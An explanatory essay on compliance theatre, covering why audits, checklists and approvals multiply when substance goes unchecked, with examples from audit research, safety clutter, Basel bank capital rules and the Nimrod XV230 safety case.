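# Compliance theatre: why audits, checklists and approvals grow when the substance cannot be checked

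## What audits check and what they leave unchecked

In an audit, someone examines an organisation or system against stated criteria and reports to a person or body that relies on the result. One fire inspector might open a fire door, let go and watch whether it swings shut and latches. Another might confirm that the building's manager has a signed, current fire-door procedure on file. Both may write "pass", and a tenant who reads only that word cannot tell which inspection took place.

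The first inspector has made a substantive check, a direct examination or test of the thing itself, whether that is a door, an aircraft or a program's behaviour. The second has done a process audit, which checks whether procedures exist and whether people followed them. If the procedure is sound and the caretaker does try every door each month, an inspector learns more from a year of his log than from one afternoon of pushing doors. But that inference depends on the caretaker keeping an honest log and on the procedure catching the faults that matter, and an inspector who looks only at the paperwork can't test either very well.

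Much compliance work takes the form of approval steps, where a project stops until a named person or body signs it off. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Either can rest on a substantive check, but both can be completed without one. A manager's signature looks the same whether they spent a week with the test results or ten seconds with the form. An official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found that its safety case had been largely a paperwork exercise.

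Compliance theatre is compliance work that makes a risk look controlled to an audience but neither changes nor tests that risk. The definition depends on the work's effect, and people often do such work in good faith, even though the word "theatre" suggests pretence.

### Power's audit society

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known explanation of why audits shift from checking the thing itself to checking the records about it. He set it out in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, and at length in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing mainly about Britain, where the word "audit" had spread from company accounts to medicine, environmental management and many other fields.

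Power starts with the financial audit. Shareholders cannot watch the managers who run their company, so a third party checks the managers' accounts. From the 1980s, British governments devolved the running of public services but wanted to keep central control, and according to Power they adopted the same solution. A ministry that no longer ran a service could still require those who did to submit to audit.

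An auditor with a few weeks cannot sit in on every operation or lecture to check the work itself, so she examines the organisation's control system. She checks whether management has a way of catching errors, whether that system produces records, and whether the records agree with each other. Over several audits, the organisation reshapes the system partly for her to examine, which Power called making things auditable. Staff start recording things they used to do without a record, managers restate their aims as things that can be counted, and the organisation hires people to deal with the auditors.

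Audits also change what people pay attention to. LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, an account of Power's research and its influence, gives the example of value-for-money audits. These were meant to direct attention to whether policies worked, but Power found that in practice they directed it to measurable outputs and cost. He reached a similar view of risk management, which concentrated on risks that are easy to audit and neglected difficult ones and those that run between organisations.

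### Two kinds of decoupling

Two decades earlier, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) had described a similar gap in *Institutionalized Organizations*, between an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) and what its people do from day to day. They argued that organisations adopt much of this structure because society regards it as proper. A firm with a personnel department and a safety programme looks responsible, attracts support and can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not either improves the work.

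General rules often fit particular cases badly. If managers enforced every rule through close inspection, they would mostly create a public record of the misfit. So they keep the formal structure on display, leave the work to the discretion of professionals, and let inspection become ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. One of their examples is a hospital that treats patients by accepted procedures and tries to ignore information on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who are committed to keeping up appearances often also work hard to make things come out right. They did not measure how common the pattern was, but offered six propositions, illustrated largely with examples from schools and hospitals.

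Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the usual reading of decoupling covers only one of two lasting gaps. That one is policy–practice decoupling, a gap between formal procedures and actual work, as when a caretaker signs the fire-door log without leaving his office. The other is means–ends decoupling, a gap between the work and its intended result, as when the caretaker tries every door every month and every door closes, but the seals have perished and would let smoke through. Bromley and Powell think the means–ends gap is more common and more consequential. Where it exists, they expect organisations to grow more complicated internally, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals.

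A determined process auditor can discover that nobody follows a procedure, for instance by comparing the log with the caretaker's movements. If people follow the procedure but it achieves nothing, she will hardly ever notice, because the records are true and someone would have to test the seals to find the problem.

Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, found both gaps among charities. They interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen organisations in the San Francisco Bay area, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some charities had adopted plans without really carrying them out. Others planned routinely, but their planning was only loosely connected to their purpose. *Decoupling revisited* also cites Power's audits as a case of the means–ends gap, because the audits take place but audit committees and audit officers handle them at some distance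 from the core work.

Rules that get firms to comply with a standard can make it harder to achieve the standard's goal. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues this about voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on timber, fish and coffee. The designers of a standard fear that firms will take the label and skip the work, so they write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But uniform rules suit varied local conditions badly, and they leave a firm that wants to achieve the goal less room to use its judgement. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the studies he cites disagree on whether such standards improve social and environmental results. Some report a benefit, while others report little or no benefit, or even a negative relation.

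### Objections, and Power's replies

Power's thesis had wide influence, but the evidence for it was weaker than its reputation suggested. LSE quotes a director at Britain's National Audit Office as saying that several ideas from the book shaped the agenda in the office's discussions with the Treasury.

In *There is no such thing as an audit society*, Maltby (2007) attacked a 1994 essay by Power almost paragraph by paragraph. Power had declined to define audit because he thought the idea mattered more than what the various practices involved. Maltby replied that anything could then count as an audit, and gave the examples of a gym's "training audit" and a school project on healthy snacks. She found his history equally loose. Officials were auditing the English Exchequer in the twelfth century, so public audit can hardly be just a recent import from company accounts.

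Maltby's most damaging criticism concerns evidence. Power wrote in 2003 that the empirical task was to gather evidence of negative consequences. A researcher who collects only cases in which audit did harm will conclude that audit does harm, an error social scientists call selection on the dependent variable. Christopher Hood and colleagues (2004), whom Maltby cites, applied that term to the audit explosion thesis. They compared public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had, if anything, declined.

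The public tends to think that an audit guarantees more than it does. Power had suggested that this suits both auditors, who earn fees to match the expectation, and regulators, who can point to a high level of assurance. Maltby answers that investors, employees and creditors lose by it and would welcome audits that work. She gives examples of checks that do. In 1997 the accountants Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to Nike's workers in Vietnam, in an audit paid for by the company itself. Standards for electrical goods help to identify products that could electrocute people. She ends by suggesting that the outcry against audit is basically experts' anger at having to account for themselves. That may be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether a given auditor checked the substance. Her examples show that nobody can presume an audit is empty just because it is an audit.

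Power (2000) had conceded part of this early in *The audit society*, an essay of second thoughts. He accepted that many of his claims needed more empirical support and that researchers still had to show that the audit explosion extended beyond Britain.

Power later added a mechanism to explain why auditing keeps spreading among people who criticise it. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), he attributes this to the audit trail, the chain of records by which an auditor can follow a reported figure back to its source. The chain begins with what he calls primary traces, such as a ticked checklist or a completed questionnaire. Each is a deliberately simplified record of something somebody did, in a form that others can add up. The organisation then combines the traces into accounts of its performance, which may in turn feed a ranking.

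Power describes three stages in the attitude of the people who produce the traces, and illustrates them with a half-fictional university researcher. A chief executive emails her to say that her work helped him, and she takes a little pride in it. Then her university has to report the impact of its research on the outside world. At first she thinks the exercise crude and takes part because her dean presses her to. At the second stage, her case study has earned the top score, the dean has congratulated her, and colleagues come to her for advice. People at this stage still criticise the exercise, but they want to improve it, not abolish it. By the third stage she solicits such emails without being pressed and files them in case of an inspection.

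In the model, people feel a "push" to resist a reductive measure and a "pull" towards a record that validates their work. Power expects the pull to win sooner where people produce the records often, while the process can stall at the grudging first stage where they rarely do. He also accepts that records can do good, because a value such as sustainability may affect what an organisation does only once somebody has to account for it.

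Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, lists three weaknesses that critics had found in the original thesis: its focus on Britain, its sampling on the dependent variable and its lack of a mechanism. He answers with the audit-trail model, which does supply a mechanism. But a model with a half-invented example can't show how often auditing displaces substance, or in which countries, so the critics still seem to be right about the sampling and the focus on Britain.

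### Why nobody tried the door

These theories describe a general tendency. In a particular case, the substance may go unchecked for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

Sometimes nobody knows how to check the substance. Wijen uses the term "opacity" for situations where observers have trouble seeing what people are doing, working out which actions cause which results, and measuring the results. For example, an inspector has no test for whether a school is turning its pupils into good citizens. An auditor in that position examines procedures because she has little else to examine, and she ought to say so in her report. A larger inspection budget would do almost nothing to solve this problem, though better methods might help.

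Sometimes a method of checking exists but nobody pays for it. Suppose a hospital has two thousand fire doors. A contractor could test them all, but the managers would rather spend the money on nurses, the fire authority is short of inspectors, and the patients, who have the most to gain, are not party to the contract. This situation underlies Power's account, and it has the simplest remedy, which is to test a random sample. If one door in twenty is faulty, an inspector who tests fifty at random has a better than 90% chance of finding at least one faulty door.

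Sometimes people who could have the substance checked prefer to leave it unchecked. Meyer and Rowan expected this of organisations, because a real inspection may damage their standing. They also expected it of outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments, which accept credentials at face value because that is more stable and certain than relying on inspection. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* goes further, arguing that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only ceremonially. More money does not help in these cases, which require someone with the right to inspect without the consent of the people who would rather not know.

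An organisation may leave something untested because it doesn't know how to check it, because checking costs too much, or because someone doesn't want the answer. From outside, all three look the same, since the paperwork is complete either way. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies. They found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm left its response to local managers, the gap might be deliberate or might emerge without anyone intending it. The gap alone therefore does not prove bad faith, and the surrounding events are better evidence. If investigators later found the fault with methods available at the time, ignorance of how to check does not explain the failure. A refusal on grounds of price points to cost.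 If somebody offered to run the test and was obstructed, or ran it and withheld the results, it is more likely that someone did not want the answer.

How far outsiders can evaluate a piece of work can also change over time. Meyer and Rowan warned that organisations and the bodies around them often redefine a product so that it becomes vaguer and outsiders have less right to inspect it. In their example, American schools went from giving fairly specific training, judged by strict criteria of efficiency, to providing loosely defined services, judged by certification. Managers who prefer to avoid a check can therefore end up saying truthfully that nobody knows how to check the work.

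## Why checklists and approvals multiply

Random sampling works on a hospital's fire doors if one door in twenty is faulty, but it does much worse with rare faults. Suppose a company makes 100,000 software changes in a year, and ten of them are dangerous. A reviewer who picks 200 changes at random, and judges each one correctly, has about a 2% chance of finding any of the ten.

Each dangerous change has a 200 in 100,000 chance of landing in her sample, so the probability that she misses all ten is about 0.998 to the tenth power, or 0.98. She would need to review about 25,900 changes, more than a quarter of the year's total, for a 95% chance of catching at least one, and about 99,500 for a 95% chance of catching all ten. If she reviews 200 changes and finds nothing wrong, the standard 95% upper confidence limit on the number of dangerous changes that year is still almost 1,500.

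Then one of the ten dangerous changes takes the company's service down, and managers respond by lengthening the review form from 20 questions to 60. The new questions cover whether the programmer had finished training, whether a manager had signed the request and whether the request cited the right policy. The reviewer now records 12,000 answers a year instead of 4,000. But she still looks at only 200 changes, so her chance of seeing a dangerous one is still 2%, and she would need to review 25,900 to raise it to 95%. If the longer form slows her down, she will review fewer than 200 and her chance will fall.

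The company could improve its odds of finding a dangerous change by targeting its reviews. If its engineers could name the 1,000 riskiest changes in advance, and eight of the ten dangerous ones were among them, 200 random reviews within that group would find at least one about 83% of the time. The company could also run an automatic test on every change. A test with a 50% chance of recognising each dangerous change would almost certainly catch at least one of the ten, though on average it would miss five. Questions about procedure can also help if the answers predict danger and the reviewer uses them to pick her sample. For example, if untrained programmers write most of the dangerous changes, asking about training before she picks the 200 would improve her chances of finding one, but asking afterwards would not.

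None of this arithmetic is difficult, so the growth of forms needs some other explanation.

### Effort follows the count

An employer can do harm by rewarding the part of a job they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

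In its simplest form the model has two tasks. An employee divides her effort between documentation, d, and substance, s. Her employer can count documents but can't observe substance, so he can make her pay depend only on d. He pays her a + b·d, where a is a fixed wage and b is a bonus for each unit of documentation. Effort costs her C(d + s), which depends on how much she does in total and not on how she splits it. She chooses d and s to maximise

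a + b·d − C(d + s).

If she moves an hour from substance to documentation, she works just as hard and her pay rises by b. So if b is above zero, however small, she does best by putting all her effort into documentation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus, unlike in most earlier models, and that within that amount they don't much mind which task they do. Suppose the employee is happy to work 40 hours a week, and each hour beyond that costs her £1 more in lost leisure than the hour before. On a fixed wage she works 40 hours, spending 10 on documentation and 30 on substance because her employer asks her to. He then offers £5 for every hour's worth of documentation. She now works 45 hours and spends them all on documentation, so the only output he can see more than quadruples.

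If the job is worth nothing to the employer without the substance, he does better to pay a fixed wage than to offer any bonus, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive and a homeowner can easily tell whether the builder is late. The builder would earn the bonus by taking less care. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the buyer can specify and monitor quality.

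In this model, penalizing a department for each missing document has the same effect as paying it a bonus for each one produced. An inspector who marks a department down for gaps in its files but can't see how well it does its work has therefore set b above zero. An outside auditor has a similar incentive if her client counts her reports but can't judge her inspections, and this is separate from any incentive created by who pays her.

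The result fails if the two tasks don't compete. In a more general version, the cost of one task can depend on how much the employee does of the other. As long as she does some of each, the best bonus for documentation is proportional to

B_d − B_s × (C_ds / C_ss).

B_d and B_s are the values to the employer of a little more documentation and a little more substance. C_ss is how quickly substantive work becomes harder for the employee as she does more of it, and C_ds is how much extra documentation adds to that difficulty. If paperwork eats into the time for testing, C_ds is positive and the employer should cut the bonus, possibly to below zero. If paperwork makes testing easier, C_ds is negative and he should raise it. For example, an engineer who must record the tension in every bolt already has her instrument on the bolt, so the record takes little extra effort, provided that taking the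 reading is less trouble than making one up. The best general test of whether a new form will do good is probably whether people have to do the real work to fill it in.

An employer who can monitor quality can safely pay for quantity, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories which pay by the piece often inspect the pieces carefully. An employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person, with a bonus, and the rest to someone on a fixed wage. Many organisations do something like this when they hire compliance staff to write the documents and leave the engineers to their work. This protects the engineers' time, but the documents then come from people who don't do the work, which is one way Bromley and her colleagues saw audits drift from an organisation's purpose.

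Ownership can also help. A fast-food franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales and owns the long-term value of the restaurant, so he has reason to look after both. Managers of chain-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus, which is sensible in the model because a bonus on sales would lead them to neglect the restaurant. Ownership protects much less against a disaster whose victims are mostly outsiders.

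The model also explains some approval steps. An employer who can't reward good work can instead restrict what else staff may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that these restrictions should be tightest where the main job is hardest to measure, so a salesperson on commission may be allowed to run private errands in working hours while a bureaucrat on a fixed salary is not. By the same logic, a firm that can't tell good engineering judgement from bad may require its engineers to get approval before they act. That can be a reasonable second best, though the person who approves may not be able to judge any better.

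Evidence that paperwork displaces substance in this way is weaker than the theory. In *‘Paper care not patient care’*, a study of hospital documentation, nurses described recording the same care in progress notes and again in detailed care plans. One listed four care plans, notes, hourly rounding sheets and syringe-driver checks. Another said she called it "paper care" because it took her away from patients. These are the nurses' own accounts, and they can't establish how many hours patients lost or whether the loss harmed them.

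### Protection from blame

Managers also add checks because the checks protect them. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes several ways officials can avoid blame. One is to follow a set procedure instead of using their own judgement, so that they can point to the procedure when something goes wrong.

Managers have a stronger incentive to keep a form than to abolish it. Suppose 10,000 people each spend five minutes a week on a form, which adds up to more than 800 hours a week. Nobody will ask the manager responsible about those hours if she keeps the form, and few people will thank her for saving them if she abolishes it. But if an accident follows, investigators will ask about the missing form, whether or not it could have helped.

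Checks can harm the people they are meant to protect. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, gives the example of doctors who prescribe more drugs and admit more patients to hospital because they fear a misdiagnosis or a lawsuit. Each admission lowers the doctor's risk but exposes the patient to infection from other patients. Haldane and Madouros suspect that bank supervisors behaved similarly before the financial crisis of 2007–08, when the duty to monitor many small risks may have led them to overlook the ones that could destroy a bank.

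People rarely admit that they create paperwork to protect themselves from blame, so the motive is hard to test. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of construction firms identified defensive documentation and blame-shifting as sources of useless safety work, alongside overlapping regulations and audits by clients. None of this research establishes what share of the paperwork the motive explains.

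### Easy to add, hard to remove

In 2018, Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities undertaken in the name of safety that do not make operational work safer. Raheemy and colleagues summarise the three mechanisms that Rae's group said produce it. Duplication means doing several similar things that serve one function. Generalisation means applying a rule outside the setting it was meant for, such as making office staff follow the protocols for high-risk field work. Over-specification means turning a simple precaution into a detailed procedure.

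Rae and his colleagues traced all three to an imbalance in which safety tasks are easier to add than to remove. Accidents and outside pressure often prompt people to add tasks, but people seldom have a reason to ask whether an existing task does any good. Later work on construction supports this. Firms often turned the corrective action after a serious event into a blanket requirement that applied well beyond the original context, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary from an Australian professional body for safety staff. One safety coordinator described a generic, outdated policy that remained in place although it no longer matched the work. RMIT's *New Findings from SHINe* also reports that the Australian construction industry often adds safety requirements and rarely if ever removes them.

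Regulators can add to the checklists and approvals even when they mean to reduce them. Under goal-based regulation, a government stops prescribing details, makes each firm responsible for its own safety system and verifies that the system exists. Several of the studies that Raheemy and colleagues review argue that firms then build elaborate internal bureaucracies to prove that it does. Power described something similar in auditing, but here the firm writes the rules as well as keeping the records.

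Raheemy and colleagues ran three focus groups with experienced safety practitioners and observed work on 11 active construction sites to find out what clutter looks like in practice. They concluded that most kinds of clutter come from how a firm carries out a safety task. An otherwise useful task becomes clutter when it is excessive, irrelevant to the job or inaccessible to the people who need it. Only one family of clutter has inherently low value, because the task itself is invalid. AIHS gives an example, which is using the rate of all recorded injuries to judge the risk of serious ones.

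There is fairly good evidence that clutter exists, but only weak evidence that it injures people. *How to reduce safety clutter*, Safety Labs' interview with Rae, makes clear that the 2018 study drew on observations its researchers had gathered across many workplace studies rather than one project designed to measure clutter. Raheemy and colleagues accept that more evidence is still needed for a direct causal link with serious injuries and deaths, and they warn that firms which cut too broadly may remove something protective.

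Much of the research relies on staff opinions about which practices are useless, and staff can be wrong. In *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023) surveyed healthcare workers in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork, duplication and intentional rounding, in which nurses visit each patient at set intervals, as low value. A nurse on a round at least looks at the patient, so staff may be complaining about a substantive check that they find tedious. A survey of opinions can't show whether the rounds catch anything.

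The imbalance may come partly from how people search for solutions. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports that of 651 ideas a new university president received for improving the institution, 70, or 11%, involved removing something. In one of the paper's puzzles, people had to make a pattern on a grid symmetrical by shading or erasing squares. Of 94 participants, 73 added squares and 18 removed them.

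These figures alone could mean that people prefer adding. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* describes a further experiment that tested whether people instead fail to think of removing. The researchers offered passers-by on a university quad a dollar to stabilise a Lego roof that rested on one small block in the corner of a large pillar. Participants could add supports at ten cents each, or remove the block so that the roof sat directly on the pillar. Of the 98 people who heard only the price of adding, 40 removed the block, compared with 60 of the 99 who also heard that removing pieces was free.

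Removal was free in both versions, so the extra sentence didn't change the incentives. It may have reminded people that they could remove something, but it may also have led them to think the experimenters would allow it. Other experiments in the series suggest that people overlook removal. Participants found the better answer, which was to remove something, more often after practice runs and less often when the researchers gave them something else to think about. FORRT's replication database lists one replication of *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. It succeeded, with participants producing 1,155 ideas for adding and 297 for removing.

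*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* suggests that overlooking what could be removed may be one reason for institutional red tape. This seems plausible for a team that has a week to respond to an accident and little time to think. But participants in the experiments did not risk their careers by removing a block. Hal Arkes, a decision researcher who took no part in the work, told Science News that leaders have reasons to avoid cuts, because they make friends by adding people and money and enemies by cutting them. Putting "what could we stop doing?" on the agenda can fix the problem if people merely overlook removal, but if they are afraid of it, they will answer politely and keep the forms.

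### Evidence that rules slow down or shrink

Schulz (1998) used the records of a large American research university to test whether each new rule makes further rules more likely. The university added rules more slowly as their number grew. Schulz's explanation is that an organisation with many rules already has a standard response to most problems. It meets fewer situations that seem new, so it learns less from them and has less reason to write another rule.

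The decline in new rules counts against the idea that existing rules lead to ever more new ones. The university's total could still have risen, because a total grows as long as new rules outnumber repealed ones. Schulz's explanation is also a little worrying. An organisation may write fewer new rules because the old ones handle its problems well, or because staff file every problem under an existing rule and stop noticing what is different about it.

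Rules can also shrink. *Weber and legal rule evolution*, a study in the journal *Organization Studies*, followed every section of a regional water law over 90 years. The law grew gradually for long stretches and then shrank quickly, and by the end it had fewer sections and less text. Most of the growth came from revisions to existing sections. Court rulings, changes of governing party and shocks such as war all drove it, which fits the clutter researchers' view that rules grow after bad events. But the legislature also cut the law back from time to time, which the construction firms seem not to do with their own rules.

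A university writes most of its own rules, but a regulated company also has to absorb rules from outside. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) uses archives and interviews to study how supranational and national rules lead to further rules inside Gasunie, a Dutch gas company. Schulz's brake may be weaker there, since a company can't decline a new legal duty because it already has plenty of procedures.

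National totals are the most dramatic figures but the hardest to interpret. Leidy Klotz, one of the researchers behind the Lego experiments, wrote in Future that American federal regulations are 17 times as long as they were in the 1950s. But the government now regulates many things that it ignored or that didn't exist then, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the growth is clutter.

### Thirty pages to 616

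The growth of bank capital rules is easier to measure, because their subject has stayed roughly the same. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. A supervisor can't judge every loan a bank has made, so the Basel accords, a series of international agreements, set a minimum ratio of capital to assets.

Basel I, published in 1988, was 30 pages long. It sorted assets into broad classes and gave them one of five risk weights, from zero to 100%, so that a bank needed less capital against safer assets. A banker could work out the capital ratio with pen and paper. Basel II, published in 2004, was 347 pages long. By 2010 the rulebook had reached 616 pages, a total that combines Basel II, an interim package called Basel II.5, and Basel III. These page counts come from Haldane and Madouros.

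Reporting grew along with the rules. The returns British banks began filing in 1974 could have around 150 entries, and by 2012 they had more than 7,500. George Blunden, a Bank of England official, had written on an early proposal for those returns that he feared they were becoming "excessively complicated". Britain also went from one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 to one for every 300 in 2011.

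Besides blame and forgetfulness, efforts to stop people exploiting simple rules also make procedures grow. Basel I used coarse risk weights, and banks exploited them. If two assets carry the same weight, a bank can hold the riskier one and earn more without holding more capital. To make the rules more sensitive to risk, regulators let banks use their own statistical models, from 1996 for trading and under Basel II for loans. A large bank's capital calculation grew from a handful of steps to several million. The models rested on short histories, perhaps 20 to 30 years of data for loans and less than five for market prices. Supervisors could no longer redo the calculation by hand and had to rely on models built by the banks, which often got a lower capital requirement for building them.

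Regulators had a simple way to check the substance of banks' models. In 2009 Britain's Financial Services Authority gave banks the same hypothetical portfolio and asked how much capital each would hold against it. If two banks give very different answers about identical assets, their models can't both be right. Haldane and Madouros urged regulators to repeat the exercise internationally.

Longer rules can be easier to follow in some respects. Brookes, Everitt and Vo (2022), also at the Bank of England, compared Basel II with the Basel III standards due to be in effect in January 2023. The newer text was more than twice as long, had more conditions per sentence and was slightly less readable. It contained 3,411 provisions, compared with 827 in Basel II, although the researchers counted paragraphs in one text and subparts in the other. But its average provision had 3 links to other provisions,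 compared with 4.5 in Basel II, and readers had to follow shorter chains of cross-references to understand it. Much of the extra length came from covering more kinds of risk.

### A simple ratio against a complex one

Haldane and Madouros also tested whether the complexity had helped. They studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed, meaning that they went into resolution or needed government intervention. Using pre-crisis figures, they compared each bank's Basel ratio, which divides capital by risk-weighted assets, with its leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and so treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike.

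The banks that failed did not have significantly different Basel ratios from the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level. When Haldane and Madouros put both measures into one regression, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure. An even simpler measure, the stock market value of a bank's equity relative to its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the Basel ratio.

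The result reversed in a sample of about 8,500 American banks, mostly small regional ones, of which 442 failed. In that sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, while the leverage ratio was not statistically significant. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for banks with simple loans, whose risks are easier to estimate. They also suggest that the leverage ratio may have stopped predicting failure because American banks were already subject to one. A bank that has to hold the same capital against every asset has a reason to choose risky assets, which pay more.

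Haldane and Madouros tried to separate the two explanations with another test on the American banks. Supervisors commonly judge a bank by its capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. A model using indicators of all five, fitted to a random 100 banks, predicted failures among other banks worse than any single indicator did, and worse than assuming the same failure rate for every bank. With so few cases, the model had fitted chance patterns in the sample. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it predicted better than the uniform rate but still worse than one measure of liquidity. This supports their case for simple measures, though it doesn't rule out that banks had been gaming the leverage ratio.

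The gaming objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to manage it. The law applies with some force to the test on large banks. No international leverage requirement existed before the crisis, so many of those banks had little reason to make their leverage ratios look good, and a ratio that nobody is managing predicts well. It might predict less well after ten years as a binding rule. This had already happened to Basel I, a simple rule that banks learned to exploit until regulators replaced it with a complicated one. Haldane and Madouros accept the danger and propose giving the two ratios more equal standing. The risk-weighted ratio would then constrain a bank that bought risky assets to get around the leverage ratio, while the leverage ratio would constrain a bank that understated its risk weights.

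They also thought the planned leverage minimum of 3% was too low. On their figures, a minimum of about 4% would have best balanced missing banks that failed against flagging banks that survived, and guarding against failure in the crisis would have required a ratio above 7%. A simple measure can still have little effect if regulators set it at a level most banks already meet.

Regulators have since kept both kinds of rule. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the accords, agreed a floor that stops banks from using their own models to bring risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. Countries have adopted the floor on different timetables, and in 2026 the leverage ratio still applies alongside the risk-weighted one. Haldane and Madouros had warned in 2012 that floors would do little by themselves to simplify the rules, because a bank would still have to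 run its models and do the standard calculation as well.

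## The Nimrod safety case

An engineer can check an aircraft's pipes by opening a panel and looking, unlike a bank supervisor, who can't examine every loan. The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. Between 2001 and 2005 its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence compiled a safety case in which they declared it safe. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

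The government commissioned an independent review from Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that if the people responsible for the safety case had shown proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

### Fuel beside a hot pipe

A Nimrod crew could shut down an engine in flight and restart it later with hot air piped from another engine through the cross-feed duct. SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, explains that the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay near one of the fuel tanks. Parts of the pipework could reach 400 degrees, and fuel that escaped into the bay could collect around it. The bay had no fire suppression system, and the crew couldn't reach it in flight.

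The hazard grew in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling system connected to the same hot pipework. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling, which created a new way for fuel to overflow.

According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, XV230's crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling from a tanker. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, the pilot of a Harrier flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

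Enemy forces in the area cut short the work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators had to infer the cause from photographs and recordings. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot pipework had ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling as the next most likely source. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The fuel's exact route may never be known, but an overflow and a leak would both have put fuel on the same hot metal, and a safety case should have dealt with both.

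Engineers can find this kind of hazard with a method called zonal analysis. They divide the aircraft into zones and ask what would happen to everything else in each zone if one system there leaked, overheated or broke. If they check an aircraft one system at a time, they may pass the fuel system because its leaks are small and the hot-air system because it works as designed, without asking where leaking fuel would land. An American aerospace standard described zonal analysis in 1996. According to later guidance from AAPWG, a British working group on ageing military aircraft, an aircraft probably needs a complete zonal analysis if its owners have modified it or flown it for a long time, and both were true of the Nimrod.

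The aircraft's history also contained warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted people to the danger. But the ministry was not tracking trends in fuel leaks, and nobody had analysed past failures of the ducts.

### Four years and two signatures

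The ministry's Nimrod project team ran the safety case in three phases. It hired BAE Systems for the first two and did the third itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took four years and cost about £400,000. In September 2002, while it was under way, new regulations made safety cases compulsory for all military aircraft.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave said that none of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, worked on the safety case, and that very few of them even knew it existed. They dealt with the aircraft's leaks and repairs, so the analysts had cut themselves off from the evidence that was easiest to get.

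BAE Systems presented its work at handover meetings in 2004. According to the Review's executive summary, the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Its representatives gave the impression that they had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell the ministry how much remained. Haddon-Cave later said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

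Both safeguards in the approval step failed. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge without adequate supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the ministry's adviser, sent an inadequately briefed person to the crucial meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Its approval could reassure the ministry even though QinetiQ had taken the manufacturer's word.

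BAE's analysts had listed the danger that destroyed XV230, a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, as Hazard H73. They had not assessed it properly, and it was among the hazards they left open and unclassified. After the sign-off, the project team went through the remaining hazards itself, on a basis that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate, and rated H73 "Tolerable".

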